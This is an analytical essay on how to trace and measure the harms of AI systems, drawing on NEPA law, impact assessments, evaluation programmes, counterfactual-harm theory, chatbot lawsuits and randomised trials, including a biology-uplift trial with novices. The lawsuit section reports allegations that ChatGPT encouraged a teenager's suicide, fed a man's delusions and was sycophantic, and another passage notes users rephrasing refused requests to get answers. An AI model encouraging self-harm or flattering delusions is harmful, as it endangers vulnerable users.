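A causal chain has no natural end. In a case about the Uinta Basin Railway, a proposed line for carrying crude oil out of Utah, the US Supreme Court had to decide where an agency may stop tracing effects. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, approved the line without a detailed study of the pollution from producing and refining the oil. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) gives the board's reasons: railways have a duty to carry all goods, so the board generally can't restrict what they carry, and it doesn't control where the oil ends up or how it is used. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court sided with them.

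Lower courts had long disagreed about the rule. According to the question presented in the Supreme Court's *Seven County Coalition v. Eagle County Colorado* (2024), five appeals courts allowed a review to stop at the limits of the agency's legal authority, while two required it to cover any reasonably foreseeable impact. On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the court held that NEPA did not require the board to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway. The court also held that judges owe agencies substantial deference in such cases.

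The main argument for this limit is relevance. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Judicial Review Under NEPA* (2025) explains that an agency may focus on the facts that matter to its decision. If the board can't turn down a railway because of a distant refinery's emissions, studying the refinery can't change the result. Another argument is delay. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction* blames NEPA reviews and lawsuits for a 17-year delay at a gold mine in Alaska, although two of its authors represented a mining association in the case. Foreseeability is also a weak limit, because almost anyone can foresee that an oil railway will lead to more burning of oil, which will have further effects.

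The argument against the limit is that it can exclude the largest effects. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* points out that some fossil fuel projects do their most significant damage upstream or downstream of the pipeline or railway. The appeals court in Washington has dropped its 2017 precedent, which required regulators to analyse the emissions from burning the gas that a new pipeline would deliver. If the agency responsible for each part of a supply chain treats the other parts as separate projects, no one may ever assess their combined effects.

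Under the ruling, an agency may still study the indirect effects of the project itself, such as runoff from the tracks that reaches a distant river. Three of the eight justices joined a separate opinion that relied on the board's lack of authority, a narrower ground than separateness in time or place.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) has since rescinded the government-wide NEPA regulations, through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule on 8 January 2026. NEPA still binds agencies, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, but they now follow their own procedures. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) records non-binding guidance from September 2025 that agencies need not analyse separate projects.

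Congress is changing the law as well. On 1 December 2026, the House sent the president a bill that would set one-year and two-year deadlines for reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). An earlier bill, the SPEED Act, limited the scope of reviews more than the Supreme Court had. Its text, as given in a report from the U.S. House of Representatives, provided that an agency "may not consider" effects separate in time or place, whereas the court had held only that an agency need not consider them.

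The reasoning in the Seven County decision is useful for AI, although the decision interprets only one statute and doesn't address what AI companies should measure. It separates two reasons to stop tracing effects, which lead to different answers for AI. The first is lack of control. The railway board had little control over the oil, but an AI provider can rewrite an answer, refuse a topic or withdraw a version, so it can rarely claim that its decision makes no difference to what users do next. The second is that someone else's project caused the effect. This reason has some force when another company builds a divorce-coaching service on the provider's model and chooses how to market it. It has little force when a user follows the assistant's own advice, because advice is meant to influence the user's decision.

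A workable rule is for the provider to trace consequences as long as a different output would change them and they could alter the decision about release. This rule includes users' regret and the burden on their partners. It probably excludes the effect on national divorce rates for a single version, although that effect might matter across many versions and companies.

### Impact assessments for AI

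Since April 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people it affects, and the score determines which of four levels applies. The level definitions rely on the duration and reversibility of the effects, which are typically brief and reversible at Level I, but irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision.

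Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation must state how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if the harm occurs. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organisations should check the text in force for the current date.

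A private company's general advice assistant would probably fall outside both rules, but the company could still use the questions from their assessments. Its answers would be forecasts, because organisations complete both assessments before they use a system, and neither assessment requires them to measure an outcome against a comparison.

### What AI evaluation programmes measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to directly observe people using AI through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to the plan NIST published in 2024, the programme aims to study "the combined system of models and people". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications.

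The pilot used three harmless scenarios: planning meals, planning trips, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. The third was a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. NIST tested applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent a fixed set of prompts, including a request for hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task until they had what they needed.

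Field testers then filled in a questionnaire, rating the information for accuracy and completeness and reporting whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the show. These questions measure belief and stated intention. Nobody checked whether testers cooked the meal or whether it made them ill. The instructions also assigned every field tester an application, so no comparison group planned meals without one.

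Even the first link was hard to judge. Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (NIST, 2025). The sample scores also depend heavily on the level of testing. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, one meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing but 2.80 in field testing. Its overall score was 6.30, so it came entirely from the scripted prompts used in model testing. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of this kind of evaluation.

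Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that AI evaluation should look beyond a system's immediate outputs, which they call first-order effects. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure only these. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. To study both, the paper recommends methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether programmes such as job training work.

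The proposal's case against relying on benchmarks is convincing, and the medical studies support it. But "second-order" is broad enough to include both a change in a user's behaviour this week and the loss of a career five years later, which need very different studies. The proposal is also vague about comparison. It has evaluators estimate what might happen without "the evaluation effort", rather than without the AI system.

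Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, turn the argument into a six-stage procedure, from asking the people affected what worries them to monitoring the system after release. Their example is a school whose staff fear that teachers will rely too much on a chatbot. To study this worry, the evaluators record how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the learning goals, then link that to students' quiz results and, later, to patterns across the school district. *CIRCLE* also recommends recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their answers extra weight, since the effects can reach them too.

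This procedure covers more of the chain than ARIA did and allows for comparison groups. However, the school is hypothetical, so there are no results from it. The paper acknowledges that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams may not be able to manage it alone.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is meant to share that cost. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes two parts that FRAME is developing. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of remote participants will use commercial AI systems for set tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" will turn the records into regular indicators of usefulness and friction. A sandbox session can show whether someone accepts an answer or spends an hour correcting it, but FRAME would have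 to contact participants again to learn what happened to them afterwards.

| Programme | Output | Belief | Decision | Outcome | Wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA field tests | Annotated conversations | Ratings of accuracy and trust | Stated intention only | Not measured | Not measured |
| CIRCLE's school example | Chatbot transcripts | Trust in the chatbot | Whether teachers check quizzes | Students' results | Patterns across a district |
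| FRAME's sandbox | Records of use | Participants' accounts | Using, adapting or abandoning the tool | Needs follow-up | Needs data from many sites |

Only the ARIA row describes measurements already taken, and the other two describe plans. The three programmes are also less independent than they look, because Reva Schwartz was the lead author of *Reality Check*, CIRCLE, the FRAME paper and NIST's plan for the ARIA pilot.

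## Choosing the comparison and attributing an effect to one output

After choosing an outcome to measure, a provider still has to decide what to compare its system with, and that choice can reverse the conclusion even if the data stay the same. Suppose the new version of the advice assistant performs worse than in the earlier examples, and 2.2% of the people who consult it about a major decision regret the decision within a year. The provider also knows the regret rate under three alternatives.

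| Alternative | Regret under the alternative | Effect of the new version among a million advice-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.0% | 2,000 more regrets |
| Search engine | 2.4% | 2,000 fewer |
| No tool | 2.6% | 4,000 fewer |

All three effects are correct. Each person has four potential outcomes, one with the new version and one under each alternative. Suppose a man is deciding whether to move abroad. He uses the new version, moves, and regrets it. He would have stayed home if he had used the old version, but would still have moved and regretted it with a search engine or no tool. The new version therefore harmed him compared with the old one, but made no difference compared with a search engine or no tool.

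The right comparison is whatever will happen if the provider decides the other way. If the question is whether to replace the old version, the old version is the alternative, and the release causes 2,000 regrets. If the question is whether to stop giving advice altogether, users will turn to something else. Suppose 60% of them would use a search engine and 40% would use nothing. Regret would then be

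0.6 × 2.4% + 0.4 × 2.6% = 2.48%

and withdrawing the assistant would cause 2,800 more regrets than keeping the new version. This calculation assumes that the people who would use nothing face the same risks as everyone else, which may be false. A trial can avoid the assumption by taking the assistant away from some users and letting them find their own substitute. The British study of medical questions did much the same when it told its control group to use whatever they normally would at home.

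Comparing an assistant with having no tool at all usually makes it look too good. The assistant can be better than nothing but worse than the old version, and releasing it would then be a mistake. The provider should therefore state its comparison before it sees the results, and should report the old version's rate even if the headline result uses a different comparison.

### Marginal risk and the drifting baseline

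Researchers who study dangerous capabilities call the same idea marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) based a framework on it for models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainty. For scam emails, this would mean finding out how many criminals already send and how many spam filters stop, then what an open model adds. The comparison can be with closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers,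 or with older technology. An open model might add a lot to what a search engine offers but very little to what a closed chatbot offers. Kapoor and colleagues found the added risk low in some cases, but judged the research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons insufficient to establish how much open models add to older technology.

Developers have written the idea into their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic's commitment to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. The companies use different tasks and criteria to test their models against these commitments, so their results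 are hard to compare.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a common measure that divides the performance of people who have the model by the performance of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 5 means that people perform five times as well with the model. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they don't show how many more people succeed. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% has the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, although the second rise adds a hundred times as many successes in a group of the same size. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers say such cases need the closest scrutiny.

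The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline can rise over time. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Suppose every company reasons this way and treats an increase below 5% as negligible, and each new model makes attackers 4% more capable than the best rival model does. Ten releases would then make attackers about 48% more capable without any company breaking its own rule (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48).

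The reply is that a company controls only its own release. If a rival's weights are already on thousands of hard drives, holding back a similar model will not remove them. A company that compared its model with the world of 2022 would therefore take credit for preventing harm that its restraint cannot prevent. OpenAI also required itself to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

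The reply is right for a single decision about a model whose equivalent is already public. It is much weaker when the rival's model is only expected, or runs on servers where the rival could still restrict it, because then each company's restraint may affect what the other does. It also doesn't address the 48%. A developer could report two figures, one measured against what is available now and the other against the tools of a fixed year. The fixed-year figure would matter most to governments, which can set rules for all companies at once. Vaccaro and colleagues' baseline of search engines, public documents and commodity software comes close to a fixed-year baseline, as long as evaluators don't start counting the previous year's chatbots as commodity software.

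### When either source would have been enough

The same problem arises with one person's decision. A woman asks the assistant whether she has enough savings to quit her job, and it says she does. That evening her career coach tells her the same thing. She quits and regrets it. Either piece of advice alone would have convinced her, but if she had received neither, she would have stayed.

Lawyers usually start with but-for causation, under which conduct caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. She would have resigned on either the assistant's advice or the coach's alone, so by this test neither caused her regret, although the two together plainly did. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined.

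Even a good experiment can miss this kind of effect. Suppose 1,000 people are in her position. If the provider withholds its advice from a random half of them, it will find no effect on regret, and the coaches will find none if they do the same, even though all 1,000 people regret resigning. Only an experiment that withholds both kinds of advice from some people would detect the joint effect. The provider can't control career coaches, but in other cases it often controls both sources of advice, such as when the assistant repeats its encouragement in a later conversation.

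### Counterfactual harm

An average effect, as the first examples showed, can hide one person's loss behind another's gain. Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead define harm person by person, by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. In a simplified form that fits the notation used here, the harm to one person is

Σ P(u′ | y, u) × max(0, V(u′) − V(u))

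The person received output y, and outcome u followed. Here u′ is an outcome that might have followed under the default output y′, and P(u′ | y, u) is the probability that it would have, given what actually happened. V is how good an outcome is for the person. The sum (Σ) runs over every possible u′, and max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero, so the formula counts only losses; reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

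Let V be 1 for a decision the person does not regret and 0 for one she does. The harm is then zero for a person with no regret, and for a person with a regret it is the probability that she would have had none under the default. In the earlier example, the harm is the 5,000 regrets caused and the benefit is the 5,000 prevented.

A trial cannot measure this harm directly. With regret at 2.2% under the new version and 2.0% under the old, the new version harms at least 2,000 people in a million, the number of extra regrets. It could harm as many as 22,000, because everyone who regrets a decision under the new version might have been content under the old one, while the new version spared a different 20,000 people. The trial's results would be the same in either case. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to make assumptions about how advice leads to regret, and the narrower estimate is reliable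 only if those assumptions are.

Choosing a default also involves a moral judgement, as the paper's example of an omission shows. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with them, but Alice has no duty to provide them, so Richens and colleagues take not giving as the default. Her action then matches the default, and the harm is zero. Similarly, if an assistant fails to mention a tax penalty for resigning mid-year, the harm depends on whether the default is silence or a warning. Silence would be hard to justify as the default if the provider markets the assistant as a careful adviser.

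Pre-emption occurs when one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. For example, Alice steals Bob's clubs, but a second thief would have stolen them if she hadn't. The basic formula gives zero harm because Bob would have lost his clubs anyway. Richens and colleagues therefore also define a path-specific version, which can leave out the effect of Alice's theft on the second thief. It compares what happened with a world in which Alice steals nothing and the second thief still stays away. Bob keeps his clubs in that world, so Alice's theft harmed him. Similarly, if the assistant convinced the woman on Monday and her coach cancelled Tuesday's session because she had already resigned, the assistant's advice harmed her.

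Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, treat pre-emption differently. They count an event as harmful if it actually caused an outcome worse than the default, even if something else would have caused that outcome later. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. The plain counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is absurd, while their definition counts it as harmful because it caused his death. They concede that a causal model alone does not settle whether somebody suffered harm, but argue that people can't debate the question without stating who or what influences whom.

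Neither version of Richens and colleagues' formula helps with the woman who heard from the assistant and the coach on the same day. The coach's advice did not depend on the assistant's, so there is no path between them to leave out, and removing one adviser leaves the other in place. Both versions therefore assign each adviser zero harm. Definitions of actual causation can handle this case better, although they disagree about whether each adviser is a cause or only the two together are.

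### Sharing the blame

Proximate cause is the legal limit on how far responsibility extends. A court asks whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct and close enough to it, or whether something else, such as another person's free choice, broke the connection. This test counts against both the assistant and the coach, because each advised her about resigning and regret is a foreseeable result of bad advice on that decision. Either could answer that she made her own decision, but people give advice to influence decisions. However, courts normally require but-for causation as well, so a court that applied both tests strictly would still find neither adviser liable.

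Game theory offers a way to divide the responsibility instead. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. If the assistant comes first, its advice adds one regret and the coach's adds nothing. If the coach comes first, the assistant's adds nothing. The assistant's share is therefore

(1 + 0) ÷ 2 = ½

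and so is the coach's. Now change the story so that she would have resigned only if both had encouraged her.

| | Either would have been enough | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regrets avoided by removing the assistant's advice | 0 | 1 |
| Regrets avoided by removing the coach's advice | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley shares always add up to the one regret that occurred, which makes them suitable for splitting a bill. The but-for figures add up to zero in one story and two in the other. But the shares are a poor guide to what the provider should change, because they are the same in both stories, while removing the assistant's advice prevents the regret in only one of them. They also depend on who is on the list. If eight friends had told her the same thing, and any one of the ten voices would have been enough, the assistant's share would fall to a tenth. (Advertisers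 often skip the arithmetic and credit the last advert a customer clicked, which would put all the blame on the coach.)

A provider deciding whether to change its assistant should therefore use the but-for effect of that change, rather than shares of the effect, which are for deciding who pays. Where the provider controls both sources, it should also test for joint effects.

### Answering many people at once

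An assistant receives nearly the same message from thousands of people and can't tell most of them apart, so whatever leads it to give one of them a certain answer will lead it to answer the others in much the same way. It is in effect choosing a policy, whereas a human adviser can treat each client as a separate case.

Suppose 100,000 people ask whether six months of savings are enough to resign on. If the assistant simply says yes, 300 of them avoid staying too long and regretting it, but 100 others, who have debts they did not mention, resign and regret it. The net gain is 200 people. If the assistant first asks about debts and dependants, some people lose patience and leave, so only 250 avoid a regret, but only 20 resign and regret it. The net gain is 230, and 80 fewer people are harmed. Nobody could discover this by examining one conversation, because a plain yes was probably fine in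 that case.

Evaluating policies instead of single outputs also removes one kind of overdetermination. A user who is refused a harmful answer may rephrase the question and get the answer on the second attempt. When that would happen, answering the first time has no effect by the but-for test, because the user would have gotten the answer anyway. The provider can still prevent the harm by changing how the model responds to every version of the question.

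Anthropic gives its model Claude similar advice in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the way of responding that is best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to fulfil even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

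Two of the factors Anthropic asks Claude to weigh correspond to ideas already discussed. One is counterfactual impact, or how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. This is marginal risk applied to an answer, and it has the same weakness, since more becomes freely available each time a model answers. The other is whether Claude would be a direct or a distant cause of the harm, which is close to the idea of proximate cause. An agent that deletes a user's files causes harm directly, while an answer that a user later misuses leads to harm through the user's choice.

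These are sensible questions for a model to consider, but its answers are guesses. Claude does not know what share of the people who ask about savings have hidden debts. Anthropic could estimate that share with a survey, and could compare two policies by randomly assigning users to them.

### Causation in lawsuits over chatbots

Courts have to decide individual cases, and OpenAI now faces many of them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son. OpenAI denied this in a filing that November, arguing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Raine had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him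 to seek help more than 100 times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* adds that the filing listed misuse of the product among the possible causes.

OpenAI's arguments do not establish whether Raine would have died without ChatGPT. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have, but they are also a reason to think he was unusually vulnerable to what it wrote. The referrals are evidence of what some replies contained, and a court would have to weigh them against the effect of the rest.

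California's test for causation is broader than the but-for test. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 case in which the state's supreme court held that causation in negligence depends on whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. This test usually gives the same result as the but-for test, but it also covers independent causes that would each have been enough to cause the harm alone. The assistant and the coach could therefore both be liable.

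The court in the Raine case does not appear to have ruled on causation or set a trial date. On 3 February 2026 a judge combined the case with 11 other suits for joint management and paused them all until a new judge took over, according to the *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) of the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco. OpenAI supported the move and Raine's father opposed it. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits and that a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

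That dispute affects the comparison because, if ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs can argue that its design was defective, and the natural alternative is then a safer ChatGPT rather than no ChatGPT. Their petition names features that a safer design might lack, including human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a memory that stores intimate details. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that no particular line of programming produces a particular reply, so it is hard to trace a harmful message to a design choice. Engineers could help by running the same conversations many times with the memory on and off and comparing the replies, but this would show only what ChatGPT would have written, not what the user would have done.

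Statistics on users in general would rarely be enough to win an individual case, because plaintiffs in civil cases normally have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. In the running example, 22,000 people in a million regret a decision under the new version, and 20,000 would have under the old. These figures show only that the chance that the new version caused any particular person's regret is at least 9%. For that minimum to exceed 50%, the new version would have to more than double the rate of regret. Lawyers on both sides therefore depend on the chat logs and the person's history.

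Two other lawsuits against OpenAI raise different parts of the causal question. In one, a woman is suing on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known of his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument about foreseeability and duty could succeed even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT. In the other case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's suit because of a parallel one in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026 and treated the cause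 of each death as a separate question, which allows for the same conversations having caused one death but not the other.

Early rulings provide little evidence about whether a chatbot caused the alleged harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's wrongful-death claim over her son's suicide to proceed against the companion chatbot maker Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

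Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The complaints describe suicides, violence and dangerous medical advice, but the main charge depends less on tracing individual harm because it concerns what OpenAI told the public.

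## Running a randomised trial of people using AI

A randomised trial measures how people who use an AI system fare on average, compared with similar people who use something else, whereas a court has to decide what a chatbot did to one person. The trial assigns people to groups at random, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials under five principles. For the advice assistant, construct validity means that the survey's questions measure regret, and internal validity means that the new version caused the difference between the groups. External validity means that the result would hold for other users, tasks or versions. Statistical conclusion validity means that the numbers are strong enough to support the claim, and transparency means that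 outsiders can check the work. A trial has to do well on all five, since even a flawless comparison is useless if it measures the wrong thing. Most of the advice comes from fields with long experience of trials, such as medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether the full set of guidelines improves trials of AI.

### What to randomise

| What chance assigns | Example | Suitable outcomes | Main weakness |
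|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | The old version answers one question and the new version the next | Immediate reactions, such as whether the user understood | Earlier answers affect later ones |
| Each conversation | One version on Monday, the other on Thursday | Results of a single task | The user remembers Monday's advice |
| Each person | One version for the whole year | Later decisions, health, regret | People influence each other |
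| Each group | One version for a whole school or workplace | Outcomes that spread between people | Needs far more people |

The provider should randomise people, because it couldn't credit a regret to either version if the same person had used both.

A trial of individuals can still mislead if there is interference, where one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Suppose 1,000 job-seekers use an assistant to write their applications, 1,000 others do not, and all of them compete for the same 200 jobs. Without the assistant, each group would have filled 100. Instead, the users fill 120 and the others 80, so the trial shows a gain of four percentage points (12% against 8%). But if everyone had the assistant, they would still fill only 200 jobs. Interference can also hide an effect. If users pass good advice to friends in the control group, both groups improve and the difference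 shrinks.

Randomising whole groups helps when people mainly influence others in the same group. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Some used a learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others carried on as usual. Pupils in the same classroom share a teacher, so their results tend to move together and each extra pupil adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of people by

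1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils, about 37 per classroom. If ρ were 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 380 pupils whom the researchers had assigned one by one.

### What the control group may use

AI is so widely available that people in a control group may use it even when the rules forbid it. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured effect falls from 20 percentage points to 15. Researchers who know how many people broke the rule can divide 15 by the difference in AI use between the two groups (100% − 25%) to recover the 20-point effect. This works only if group assignment affects success solely through the use of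 AI.

It is better to prevent the problem, and the guidelines recommend restricting access and keeping activity logs. They also call for both groups to use the same interface, so that researchers don't credit the AI with the benefits of a better layout.

Another solution is to let everyone use AI and randomise the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design suits a provider choosing between two versions, but it can't show how much either model adds to unaided work.

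### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. If a trial tests 20 unrelated outcomes this way and the treatment affects none of them, it still has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The provider should therefore choose one primary outcome, such as regret at twelve months, and publicly register it with the planned analysis before collecting data. The provider can still change the plan later, but readers will be able to see the change.

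The guidelines lower the threshold to 0.005 for new claims about AI. A trial then needs about 70% more people to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. The strict threshold makes sense for claims of benefit, but it is risky in a search for harm, where missing an injury may be worse than raising a false alarm. The provider could require strong evidence before advertising that the new version reduces regret, but act on weaker evidence that it increases regret.

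Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Participants can usually tell whether they have AI, but often can't tell which version, so a provider comparing versions could blind its users. Graders and analysts rarely need to know the assignment in any trial.

The provider should also keep both versions fixed during the trial. If one is updated partway through, the trial will measure a mixture of two products. If an update is unavoidable, the provider should record its date and report whether the results changed after it.

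### People who leave

Suppose 10,000 people use each version, and 200 in each group later regret their decisions, so the new version has no effect on regret. The new version asks probing questions, which drive away 1,000 people with shaky plans, 60 of whom later have regrets. If the provider counts only the 9,000 who stayed, it finds 140 regrets, or 1.6%, compared with 2% for the old version, and wrongly concludes that the new version works better.

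The standard protection is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used what they were assigned. This requires the provider to know what happened to the people who left. If those people also stop answering surveys, the provider can only estimate their outcomes from what it knows about them, and test how much the result would change if the estimates were wrong. Uneven dropout can itself be a sign of harm, so the guidelines recommend monitoring it during the trial.

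### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most demanding trials so far, which tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work that could be misused. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

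Active Site blocked AI on the control group's devices and network, and only four of its 76 members reported using it to study. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had AI. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, so the trial tested access to the best models available that summer rather than any one model.

The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

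The trial found no significant difference, but it had too few successes to rule out an effect of AI. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the real rates were far lower. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

To support a claim of no important effect, researchers have to state the smallest effect that would matter and show that the interval excludes it. Whether this trial can support such a claim depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. By a rough calculation, the completion rate with AI could be from 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors gives a 15-point gain as an example of a future result that would inform policy. The trial rules out a gain that large for these novices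 and models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of a small success rate, which could matter if many people tried.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated effect on a typical task was a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. This estimate draws on far more successes than the primary outcome does, but the team chose the analysis after the trial. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people took the steps in sequence and an early lead carries forward. AI most plausibly helped modestly, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

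Leaving out the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions would have moved one result past the usual threshold for statistical significance. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among those who stayed, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But the people who stayed in the AI group may differ from those who stayed in the control group. In its main analysis, the team counted everyone who left as not completing the work.

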